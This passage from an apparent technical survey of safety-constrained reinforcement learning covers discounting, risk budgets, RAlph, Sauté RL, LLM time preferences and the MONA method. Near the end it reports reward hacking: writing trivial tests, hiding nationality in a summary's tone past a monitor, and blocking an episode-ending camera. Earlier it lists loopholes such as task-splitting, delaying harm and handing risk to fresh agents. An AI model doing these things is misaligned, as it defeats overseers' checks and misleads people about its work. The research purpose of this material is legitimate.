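A safety limit can also prevent one policy from being best at every high discount factor. Return to the repairable machine and discount reward and broken time by the same factor. Multiplying both sums by $1-\gamma$ keeps them on a per-step scale, so the limit remains 5%. If the machine starts in working order, the best stationary policies are:

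| Discount factor | Probability of Fast | Actual long-run share of time broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.579 | 5.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.532 | 5.05% |
| 0.9999 | 0.527 | 5.005% |
| No discounting | 0.526 | 5% |

The probability of running Fast keeps changing as it approaches 0.526. Each discounted policy also slightly exceeds the long-run limit, because discounting gives extra weight to the early steps, when the machine hasn't had time to break.

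Shwartz and Altman (1991) studied this kind of convergence in finite problems. They gave conditions under which the best value changes continuously with the discount factor, and obtained the best average-cost value and policy as limits of the discounted ones. For a machine like this, a designer can therefore use a discount factor close to 1 and tighten the constraint slightly.

The two rooms show why such a result needs conditions. With a discount factor $\gamma$ for both reward and safe steps, the best stationary policy leaves the first room with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ per step and never returns. Its discounted value is $\gamma/2$, which approaches the correct value of 0.5 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but none of these policies is useful. For every $\gamma$ below 1, the agent eventually spends all its time in the unsafe room, although half its steps should be safe. At $\gamma =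 0.999$, it leaves the first room after about 1,000 steps on average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probability of leaving approaches zero, and a policy that never leaves the first room earns nothing.

Hutter warns more generally that the limit of a sequence of good policies can perform very badly. His example is again a single reward that grows slightly the longer the agent waits. An agent that will live for $m$ steps should collect the reward at the last step, so the limit of these policies as $m$ grows never collects it.

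His main theorem compares the long-run average reward with the discounted value of the agent's future rewards, measured from later and later dates while the discounting stays fixed. It holds for almost any discount weights and any sequence of rewards. If both quantities converge, their limits are equal.

Either can fail to converge. Suppose rewards come in alternating runs of ones and zeros, each one step longer than the last. The average reward approaches one half. But with a constant discount factor of 0.95, about half of the remaining discount weight falls within the next 14 steps, so an agent early in a long run of zeros expects almost no discounted reward, and one early in a long run of ones expects almost the maximum. The best time-dependent plan for the two rooms has this kind of pattern. Its average meets the target exactly, but an agent that looks only a few steps ahead will see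 either nearly perfect safety or almost none.

Hutter's weights, $1/(k(k+1))$ for step $k$, avoid this gap. The number of future steps that carry half of the remaining weight grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 1,000 steps ahead. With such weights, the future discounted value converges if and only if the average reward does.

### What finite data cannot establish

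Any objective that gives full weight to the distant future limits what an algorithm can be guaranteed to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study requirements written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always stay upright" or "eventually reach the goal". They prove that an algorithm can guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that it will find a policy within a chosen distance of the best after finitely many trials only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run has met the requirement. "Never break the machine" doesn't meet this condition, because the machine may still break after any number of safe steps.

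Their explanation uses two environments, each with two buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability $p$ of leading to permanent safety, and each press of the other has the same probability of leading to permanent disaster. Otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button is which. An agent that always presses the safe button never reaches disaster, while one that always presses the other button is certain to reach it eventually.

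After $N$ presses, the probability that the agent has seen any effect is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a billion, the agent has at most a 0.1% chance of seeing an effect in a million presses, and if it sees none, it has to guess. For any number of presses, $p$ can be small enough that the agent will probably still have to guess, even if it can return to the start any number of times.

This doesn't contradict the guarantees for average reward, because those algorithms receive extra information. For instance, Wei and colleagues assume a known bound $B$ on how long a policy takes to settle. With the two buttons, that time is $1/p$, so knowing $B$ rules out values of $p$ too small to detect.

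A direct way to supply such information is to assume a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Yu, Bae and Lee report that Castellano and colleagues (2022) used an assumption of this kind to bound the number of samples needed to learn the smallest workable safety budget. If no possible event has a probability below 0.001, an action that causes no breakdown in 3,000 trials is probably safe forever, because any possible breakdown would have occurred by then with about 95% probability. But this reasoning requires knowing that no rarer failure exists. A one-in-a-million hazard would violate the assumption and go undetected in 3,000 trials 99.7% of the time.

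Another reply is to require safety only for a fixed period. If a 1% risk over 10,000 steps is acceptable, the agent can ignore any hazard below about one in a million per step. Three million presses are enough to detect a larger hazard with 95% probability. Yang and colleagues also mention methods that report a range for the probability of success instead of guaranteeing a given accuracy, though in the worst case the range is uninformative.

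Discounting makes learning possible in much the same way as a fixed period does. With a safety discount factor of 0.999, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster at each step adds only about one in a million to the discounted risk. An agent that misses this hazard therefore scores almost the same, even though the hazard makes disaster certain over an endless run.

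## Learning algorithms for mixed objectives and what experiments show

The agent on the two-speed machine is given every probability, so it can compute the best plan before it starts. A learning agent has to estimate reward and risk from experience, usually with an algorithm designed for a single reward.

### Separate estimates of reward and risk

Geibel and Wysotzki start from Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which the agent keeps a table $Q(x,u)$ of the discounted reward it expects after taking action $u$ in state $x$. They add a second table, $\bar Q(x,u)$, for the probability of ever entering an error state. Suppose an action brings reward $r$ and safety cost $c$ and leads to state $x'$. The agent then moves both estimates towards what it has just seen:

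$$\begin{aligned}Q(x,u)&\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,Q(x',u^*)\,],\\ \bar Q(x,u)&\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(x,u)+\alpha\,[\,c+\bar Q(x',u^*)\,].\end{aligned}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. Only the first update contains a discount factor. The action $u^*$ maximizes the combined score $\xi Q-\bar Q$ in the next state, where $\xi$ is the weight on reward. The weight on risk relative to reward is therefore $1/\xi$, which plays the role of the Lagrange multiplier.

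The algorithm finds the weight by raising it from zero:

1. With $\xi=0$, reward counts for nothing, so the agent learns the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy breaks the limit, no policy can meet it.
2. The agent raises $\xi$ a little, resets the learning rate to 1 and continues from its existing estimates until its policy settles.
3. It repeats this until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit.

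Geibel and Wysotzki search only among stationary, deterministic policies, for efficiency and to keep the agent's behaviour predictable. On the two-speed machine, this restriction leaves the whole risk allowance unused. One Fast step followed by Slow forever gains 0.455 of reward for 0.01 of risk, so Fast scores higher than Slow once $\xi$ exceeds about 0.022. The agent then learns to run Fast at every step, and its lifetime risk rises from 0 to 100%, so the algorithm has to fall back on running Slow at every step.

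### Why unequal factors can make learning oscillate

If reward and risk have the same discount factor, $\xi Q-\bar Q$ is the value of a single reward, $\xi r-c$, and the usual proofs of convergence apply. If the factors differ, there may be no stationary policy that is best for the combined score, and the agent's preferred action can keep changing.

Suppose a waste tank has a 1% chance of bursting at each step until the agent repairs it. The repair costs 1 unit of reward and removes the danger for good. Reward has a discount factor of 0.9, risk has none, and $\xi=0.5$. If the agent expects to make the repair at the next step, repairing now scores $-0.5$ and waiting scores

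$$-0.5\times0.9\times0.99-0.01\approx-0.456,$$

so it waits. But if it always waits, the tank is certain to burst. The estimated risk climbs towards 1, the score for waiting falls towards $-1$, and repairing looks better again. Whichever action the agent settles on, its estimates end up favouring the other.

Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that learning still converges, perhaps to a suboptimal policy, if the agent can never return to a state it has left. Giving risk the same discount factor as reward removes the convergence problem even when the agent can revisit states. This has the same effect as subtracting $1/\xi$ from the reward whenever the agent enters an error state.

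### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the algorithm on a 6-by-6 grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal lies close to both edges, and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent moves one square at a time, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the other three directions. Reaching a goal earns 1. Reward has a discount factor of 0.9, while risk is undiscounted and limited to 13% from every square outside the error states.

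Under the minimum-risk policy, only the 11 error states exceed the risk limit. This policy heads for the farther goal from some squares, and its mean value is 0.442. The policy with the highest reward has a mean value of 0.46, but it puts two more squares above the limit. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64 with a policy between these two, which again left only the error states above the limit. At that weight, failing with certainty cancels about 1.56 units of discounted reward.

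Geibel and Wysotzki expected oscillation because the agent can revisit squares, but the policy settled as the learning rate fell towards zero. When they then gave risk a discount factor of 0.9 during learning, while still using the undiscounted risk to choose the weight, the agent learned the same policy.

This experiment is a weak test of the discount factor. An agent beside an edge can fail on its next step, so the grid has few ways to fail slowly, and the highest mean value is only 4% above that of the safest policy. A stationary policy also takes the same risk in a given square however long the run has lasted, so it cannot take risks early and become cautious later. Geibel and Wysotzki's larger application, a simulated tank feeding a distillation column, discounts neither signal.

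### RAlph: planning with a risk limit

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm that maximises expected discounted reward while limiting the undiscounted probability of entering a failure state. RAlph allows randomised policies and tracks the remaining risk. Its search method comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go.

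Before each action, RAlph builds a tree of possible futures by simulation. It explores branches that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. A predictor, trained on earlier episodes, estimates the reward $v_h$ and the risk $r_h$ still to come from each leaf $h$ of the tree. RAlph then solves a linear program over the probabilities $x_h$ of reaching the leaves:

$$\max\;\sum_{h} x_h\,\big[R(h)+\gamma^{\,n(h)}v_h\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_h x_h\,r_h\le\Delta.$$

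Here $R(h)$ is the discounted reward collected on the way to the leaf, $n(h)$ is the number of steps taken and $\Delta$ is the risk limit. Other constraints make the probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and the known transition probabilities. The discount factor appears in the objective but not in the risk limit.

In one of the paper's examples, a risky action earns 1 and leads to failure half the time, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The alternative earns nothing and ends in a harmless state. The limit on total risk is 60%, and the predictor currently estimates the later risk at 40% after surviving the risky action and at 10% after the alternative. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$, its estimated total risk is $0.1+0.6p$, so the linear program sets $p$ to 5/6.

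If the agent takes the risky action and survives, RAlph updates the threshold. The action fails half the time, so the remaining risk can be at most 20%, because $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$. The same calculation keeps a replanning agent on the two-speed machine within its allowance.

The update becomes less reliable when an action has several safe outcomes. RAlph sets the new limit as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible after every outcome that did not occur, so it can assign the same spare risk to more than one branch. If two outcomes are equally likely, either can be made perfectly safe, and the limit is 10%, then whichever occurs receives an allowance of 20%. An agent that used the full allowance in both cases would have a total risk of 20%. The predictor can also be wrong. Brázdil and colleagues give up formal guarantees to make the algorithm faster.

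### RAlph's benchmarks

Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on four mazes and two gambling problems. In the mazes, a robot collects gold, receives a small penalty for each step and may be destroyed if it enters a trap. In the gambling problems, the agent chooses between a safer bet and a riskier one with a higher expected gain, and fails if it loses all its wealth.

Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, a planner that Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. Like RAlph, RAMCP solves a linear program over a search tree, but it does not learn from earlier episodes. It originally limited the probability of a low discounted payoff, so a late disaster might not violate the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 100 at step 100 lowers the payoff by only about 0.6.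 For the comparison, they changed the limit to cover failure states.

Each evaluation consisted of 1,000 episodes and had an hour to finish. These are the results for a 10% limit in the mazes and a 5% limit in the gambling problems:

| Problem | Number of states | RAMCP: payoff | RAMCP: risk | RAlph: payoff | RAlph: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 30.8 | 8.2% | 46.8 | 9.4% |
| Maze 2 | 44 | Timed out | – | 65.8 | 7.5% |
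| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 93.2 | 64.9% | 281.7 | 0.1% |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | Timed out | – | 1,311 | 6.2% |
| Gambling 1 | 50 | 17.8 | 23.4% | 23.3 | 3.5% |
| Gambling 2 | 200 | Timed out | – | 97.3 | 0.7% |

RAlph stayed within the limit in every case. RAMCP far exceeded it in the third maze because its search was too slow to find a good plan, and five times as many simulations per step reduced the risk only to 41%.

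In the smallest maze, RAlph's payoff rose from 40.0 with no permitted risk to 46.8 at a 10% risk limit and 52.4 at 25%. In the largest maze, removing the limit lowered the payoff from 1,311 to 1,276. A limit can help the search by ruling out dangerous branches, but training time may also explain the difference, since the unrestricted version trained for only 26 seconds and the limited one for 821.

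In another small maze, RAlph was allowed no risk, and moving directly towards the gold could push the robot into a trap. RAlph instead had the robot circle through four safe squares until a random shift carried it past the danger.

In the gambling problem with 200 states, RAlph generally chose the safer bet when its wealth was low and the riskier one when it was high. It delays the riskier bets because a loss is less likely to ruin it once it has built up wealth. On the two-speed machine, discounting alone determines when the agent takes risks.

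These experiments limit risk over an episode of fixed length. RAlph treats the risk after the last step as zero, so it would need another way to protect a machine that keeps running.

### A risk budget for each step

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total risk limit into thresholds for each step in advance. One policy pursues discounted reward, while a backup policy learns to minimise the probability of a violation, which counts equally whenever it occurs. Before each action, the agent checks the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If that risk reaches the step's threshold, the backup policy acts instead. The thresholds add up to no more than the total limit, so in an endless run they must shrink towards zero.

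The choice of thresholds can determine when the agent takes its risks. On the two-speed machine with its 5% limit, dividing the limit evenly over 100 steps rules out Fast. A series that starts at 2.5% and halves at each step allows Fast only on the first two steps, because the third threshold is below 1%. This series makes the agent take its risks early, whatever its discount factor. In small test problems, Goodall and Belardinelli found that comparable methods could not reliably enforce the limit while also earning high rewards.

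### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

An agent can also handle a limit by observing how much of its allowance is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this quantity to the state of an ordinary learning problem. It starts at the limit $d$ and changes after each safety cost $c_t$:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

If $z_t$ falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step in place of its normal reward. As the penalty grows, the problem approaches one in which every run must stay within the limit. The method changes only the environment, so it works with many existing learning algorithms.

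Dividing by $\gamma_c$ makes an unused allowance grow exponentially when $\gamma_c$ is below 1. With $d=1$ and a safety discount factor of 0.99, the allowance passes 100 after 459 harmless steps, and from then on it grows enough at each step to offset another violation. With a factor of 1, an unused allowance stays the same.

Sootla and colleagues used a safety discount factor of 1 for their own method in all experiments, but the factor varied among the methods they compared it with. They trained each method from five random starting points and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs. In one task, the agent swings up a pendulum while limiting its time near an unsafe angle. Three popular algorithms kept every run within the limit once they had the extra state and penalty. Versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the limit in some runs, as did Constrained Policy Optimization.

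In a double-pendulum task, the methods with an average limit favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but individual runs varied widely. In a more complex robot navigation task, Sauté RL broke the limit a few times, while the other methods broke it regularly. Sauté RL also earned somewhat less reward on average.

These comparisons change several things at once. Sauté RL applies its limit to every run, while most of its rivals apply theirs to an average, and the methods also differ in memory and discounting. Removing the allowance from the state while keeping the penalty tests memory more directly. On the double pendulum, this made the agent much too cautious and it earned much less reward, apparently because it could not tell how much of the allowance it had used. On the single pendulum, the change made little difference. Every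 run began in nearly the same position, so runs tended to have similar allowances at the same point.

Sootla and colleagues also trained an agent with a limit of 60 and then tested it with limits of 40 and 80 by changing the initial allowance. It performed about as well as agents trained for those limits. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and above made unusual runs more common, which they attribute to numerical problems.

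An agent may also need memory to meet an average limit. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two permitted paths through a hazard. The paths cross, and switching paths at the crossing would exceed the limit. A robot that sees only its current position cannot tell which way to continue. The paper also proposes starting training with a strict limit and gradually relaxing it, which its experiments suggest reduces harm during training.

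*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. It reports higher reward, better constraint compliance, or both, compared with leading methods on several benchmarks.

An allowance based on observed harm doesn't work for the original two-speed machine. A breakdown counts as 1 unit of harm, but a Fast step that the machine survives counts as 0, so the allowance stays at 0.05 however many Fast steps it survives. If every run must stay within the allowance, the agent can never run Fast, because a single breakdown would exceed it. To follow the best plan, the agent has to subtract the probability of failure it has accepted, as RAlph does, which requires an estimate of the hazard.

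### Using the multiplier as memory

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, include the Lagrange multipliers in the state. Their objectives are undiscounted long-run averages. In a simple example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in the area between them. If either region's multiplier is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, it spends half its time in the middle area. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same. No fixed multipliers reliably make the agent divide its time correctly.

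Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy for many possible weights and keep updating the weights while the agent operates. The weight on a region rises while the agent spends too little time there and falls once the agent has spent enough, so it tracks how far behind the agent is. The agent meets the limits on average over the long run, even though each of the behaviors it switches between would break them.

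In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met the requirements. In the simpler example, a standard method that learns a new policy whenever the weights change was slow to switch policies. One weight crossed the point where the policy should switch after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy did not change until about 390,000. The delay led to larger temporary violations than occurred with the augmented state.

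Even when such a method works, its guarantee covers only the average and sets no fixed limit on how long the agent may neglect a region. Yu and colleagues also build memory into the penalty but cap the penalty's size, whereas the ideal version of Sauté RL imposes an infinite penalty as soon as the allowance runs out.

### Training on one sum and scoring on another

In much of the field, researchers judge an agent by a different quantity from the one it learns to limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) follows the usual definition, which limits a discounted sum of costs, with the same discount factor as for reward. But test scores usually count costs equally throughout an episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies a limit of 25 to the cost of an episode and checks the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning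 toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) measures the share of steps with a violation, in testing and over all of training.

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and may contain 25 violations. With a safety discount factor of 0.99, 25 evenly spread violations have a discounted sum of about 2.5. A designer who forgets to convert the limit and caps the discounted sum at 25 would permit 250 evenly spread violations. Even with the converted limit, the true number of violations depends on their timing:

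| Timing of violations | Discounted sum | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| As early as possible | 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| Evenly spread | 2.5 | 25 |
| Every step from step 367 on | 2.5 | 633 |

The designer can correct the total cost by adjusting the multiplier according to the undiscounted cost of each test episode, much as Geibel and Wysotzki chose their weight by the true risk, but the agent would still judge individual actions by discounted harm. At a discount factor of 0.99, harm that occurs 100 steps after an action has 37% of its full weight. A multiplier large enough to restore the full weight of that harm would make immediate harm count 2.7 times as much as it should.

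Discounting can also change which of two recovery plans looks safer. Yun and colleagues prove that their discounted measure of reaching safety is positive exactly when the undiscounted probability is positive, so it separates possible recoveries from impossible ones. However, it may rank the possible ones differently than the undiscounted probability does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain recovery after 200 steps scores 0.13, while a 50% chance of recovering immediately scores 0.5.

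### Experiments that change the safety discount factor

Few experiments isolate the effect of discounting harm. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid comparison comes closest because it changes only the discount factor used to learn risk, but changing it was unlikely to make much difference on that grid.

In one experiment, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces an estimate of the probability of reaching an unsafe state with an estimate of discounted cost. The two quantities have different scales, so the replacement also changes the strength of the safety penalty. Any difference in the results could come from the discounting, the penalty strength, or the use of a sum of costs instead of a probability. Thomas and colleagues also tuned the safety discount factor, but on robots that fail soon after losing their balance.

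The evidence for the main predicted effects is therefore uneven:

- **Early risk.** So far the support comes from theory and the climate model, because the experiments with learning agents do not isolate the effect. Brázdil and colleagues show how risk depends on wealth, and Sootla and colleagues report the total cost of each run, so neither result shows whether discounting moved risk to earlier steps.
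- **Postponed compliance.** This also remains a derived result for learning agents with discounted reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed agents that repeatedly broke a requirement and made up for it later, but those agents did not discount reward and did return to compliance.
- **Late harm.** Experiments with humanoid robots found that a discounted equation gives less accurate safety boundaries. They did not show an agent deliberately delaying harm to satisfy a discounted limit.

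An experiment could test whether agents move harm earlier or later. It would use the machine whose Fast steps count as violations, with a reward discount factor of 0.99 and a target violation rate of 1%. With a safety discount factor of 0.999, the corresponding limit on total discounted violations is 10, and the best plan runs Fast for the first ten steps and then almost always Slow. With a safety factor of 0.9, the limit is 0.1, and the best plan runs Slow until about step 44 and Fast forever after. Over 1,000 steps, the agent would commit about 10 violations in the first case and 956 in the second.

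The agent must be able to observe the time or its remaining allowance. A stationary policy on this machine would run Fast with probability 0.01 under either factor and commit about 10 violations. Many standard agents keep track of neither the time nor the allowance, so a benchmark could miss the effect even if the objective strongly rewards it. In more complicated tasks, the state may reveal how much time has passed, for example through a robot's position on its route or its battery level.

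## Choosing time preferences for agents that run for a long time

Designers often set safety limits one task at a time, but an agent may carry out thousands of tasks. If each of 1,000 independent tasks carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

To keep that chance down to 5%, each task may carry a risk of only about one in 19,500.

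Discounted reward also covers only a short period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a two-speed machine that runs for 1,000 steps does nearly all its work after the discount has reduced the weight of rewards to almost zero.

### Limits per task, per agent and per group

Suppose 100 agents each carry out 1,000 tasks, and the designer sets a limit of 0.1%. The result depends on what the limit applies to:

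| The 0.1% limit applies to | Risk per task, if spread evenly | Risk over one agent's life | Risk that any agent has a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Each agent | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The whole group | 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that failures are independent, but agents that are copies of one model with the same fault may fail together. In the extreme case, a per-task limit leaves only a 0.1% chance of any failure, but all the agents would then fail at once.

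Stricter limits are also harder to check. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in 1,000, but showing that it is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI evaluator METR explains that even to measure the length of task an AI system completes 99% of the time, METR would need many more tasks than it has, and they would have to be very short.

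Each kind of limit has a different loophole. Under a per-task limit, the agent or its operator can increase the total risk allowed by splitting the work into more tasks. A thousand hours of work permits a 63% risk when divided into one-hour tasks, but only 3.6% when divided into 37 tasks of 27 hours. The agent can also delay harm until after the task ends, for instance by filling a drum that will leak later.

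A limit per agent removes the gain from splitting tasks, provided the agent's allowance carries over between tasks. But the agent can still hand a risky step to a new agent with a full allowance, and an operator can replace an agent that has used up its allowance. The designer therefore has to decide whether a copy or an updated version counts as a new agent.

A limit on the whole group closes that route if new agents share the existing allowance. But each agent then has a reason to use the allowance before the others do. Even agents that cooperate will use it quickly if they discount reward. If 100 two-speed machines share a 5% limit, discounting favours running five of them Fast on the first step. Also, a limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe stops restraining the group once a catastrophe has happened. Limiting the expected number of catastrophes avoids this.

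### Training episodes and the length of tasks

Developers usually train language-model agents in finite episodes, where the model attempts a task and receives a score. They often don't discount the score, partly because an episode can contain many thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that the model produces. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a score 5,000 tokens away would have less than 1% of its full weight.

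Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also gives every token equal weight. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) added a weight that decays along the answer, because the early tokens matter most to its quality. This gained 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality. In their theoretical analysis, they still evaluate the result with a discount factor of 1.

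In such an episode, rewards up to and including the last step have full weight, and later rewards have none. On the two-speed machine, a discounting agent runs Fast early to get the extra reward sooner. Without discounting, the extra reward is worth the same at any step, but an early breakdown loses more future reward, so it is better to run Fast at the end. In a 100-step episode, running Fast for the first five steps gives an expected total of 50.1, barely more than the 50 from always running Slow, while running Fast for the last five gives 52.4.

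With no safety limit, the agent would run Slow for 31 steps and Fast for the last 69, and half the machines would be broken at the end. The owner may want to use them again, but the agent's reward doesn't account for that. Rewarding the agent with more than 50 units for handing over a working machine would fix this, because a 1% risk of losing that reward would then outweigh the 0.5 units gained from a Fast step.

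METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. A thousand 27-hour tasks would take a person more than 13 years of full-time work, so an agent's working life can be far longer than any episode it was trained on.

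The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in the horizon is much easier in that range than above it.

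The tasks that agents can complete inside companies may be shorter than METR's tests suggest. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the true horizons are shorter, an agent will complete more tasks in its working life, so a limit per task will protect even less.

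### Which results apply to a trained model

The theorems on mixed objectives concern an agent that maximises a known objective. Training adjusts a language model's parameters to raise its score, but the trained model may follow learned habits without representing an objective at all. Whether a theorem applies to the model therefore depends on the proof's assumptions.

Some results depend only on the agent's behaviour. Small risks add up whatever the agent's goal, and any policy with a constant chance of catastrophe eventually leads to one. A model that starts each task with no record of earlier ones can't account for the risk it has already taken, so it can't keep to a lifetime limit without outside help. Training also doesn't penalise harm that appears after scoring, so it won't discourage the model from delaying harm, though the model won't necessarily try to do so.

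The exact plans and trade-offs don't carry over. For example, running Fast for five steps is best only for an agent that knows the hazard and computes the optimal policy. Results about agents that restrict their own later choices also apply only if the agent predicts those choices and prefers some of them to others.

The discount factor used in training also doesn't determine how far ahead the finished model plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. They add that a model may pursue a long-term plan that its reward never encouraged if developers have given it a character that leads it to.

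### What language models choose when asked about time

Researchers have measured time preferences in language models mostly by asking them to choose between sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting. Among models with consistent answers, the more capable ones came closer to this pattern.

A model that acted on such preferences would be time-inconsistent. Suppose it divides the value of a sum $D$ days away by $1+0.01D$. It then prefers \$100 now to \$150 in 100 days, because the later sum is worth only \$75 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about \$21.5 and \$26.5, so it prefers the \$150, but once the year has passed it would prefer the \$100.

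In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate $k$, such that a person or model values a sum $D$ days away at $1/(1+kD)$ of its face value. Human controls had a $k$ of about 0.013, and the language models' values were between a third and an eighth of that. Money a year away would therefore keep 17% of its value for the people and 39–63% for the models.

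The models' patience was unstable, however. Reasoning in writing before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A short exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) implies far steeper discounting. A model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait when the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. If the discount rate were constant, money a year away would keep only 2–6% of its value. Asked why it had switched, the model described human habits and mentioned hyperbolic discounting.

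Other models' answers don't fit any sensible discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the extra payment for waiting rose or the delay shortened.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between \$20,000 in six months and at least \$100,000 in ten years, and sometimes stated that only results before a deadline would count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended on the order of the options. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly 95–100% of the time, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule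 that failed at longer deadlines.

These answers are about money, and a model may behave differently during a long task. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose on behalf of a user between \$100 now and another sum later. The best choice depends on the user's circumstances, such as the interest on any debts, so a patient answer may just be good financial advice. *EconEvals* also tests whether a model can apply a given interest rate. At 10% a year, it should require more than \$110.52 to wait a year. A model that passes this test can calculate with a discount rate but may not have one of its own.

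For a mixed objective, the designer needs to know two discount rates, one for reward and one for harm. An agent's choices about money can't show how it discounts harm. A better test would give the agent a long task with a real risk allowance and record when it takes risks.

Even a reliable measurement of a model's stated preferences may stop being accurate, because those preferences can be changed without retraining. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a chosen vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations, the model's odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. A stronger intervention made its writing worse.

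### The case for short-sighted reward

An agent trained to look far ahead can learn long plans that raise its score in ways people don't want or notice. Farquhar and colleagues propose preventing this with MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises only its reward for the current step, as if its discount factor were zero. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

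$$\text{reward for a step}=r^{\text{immediate}}+r^{\text{approval}}.$$

The agent can still carry out a long project, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly prepares for a later trick, because training doesn't credit early steps with later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its score was high even though its code often failed proper tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower score but wrote better code.
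- A language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor didn't detect this. Under MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decision.
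- In a simple grid, an agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. An agent that looked many steps ahead learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice. An agent that looked one step ahead did what the designers intended.

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also made the approval less accurate. The agent then needed to look further ahead to complete the task, but even with large errors, it completed the task without blocking the camera over some range of horizons.

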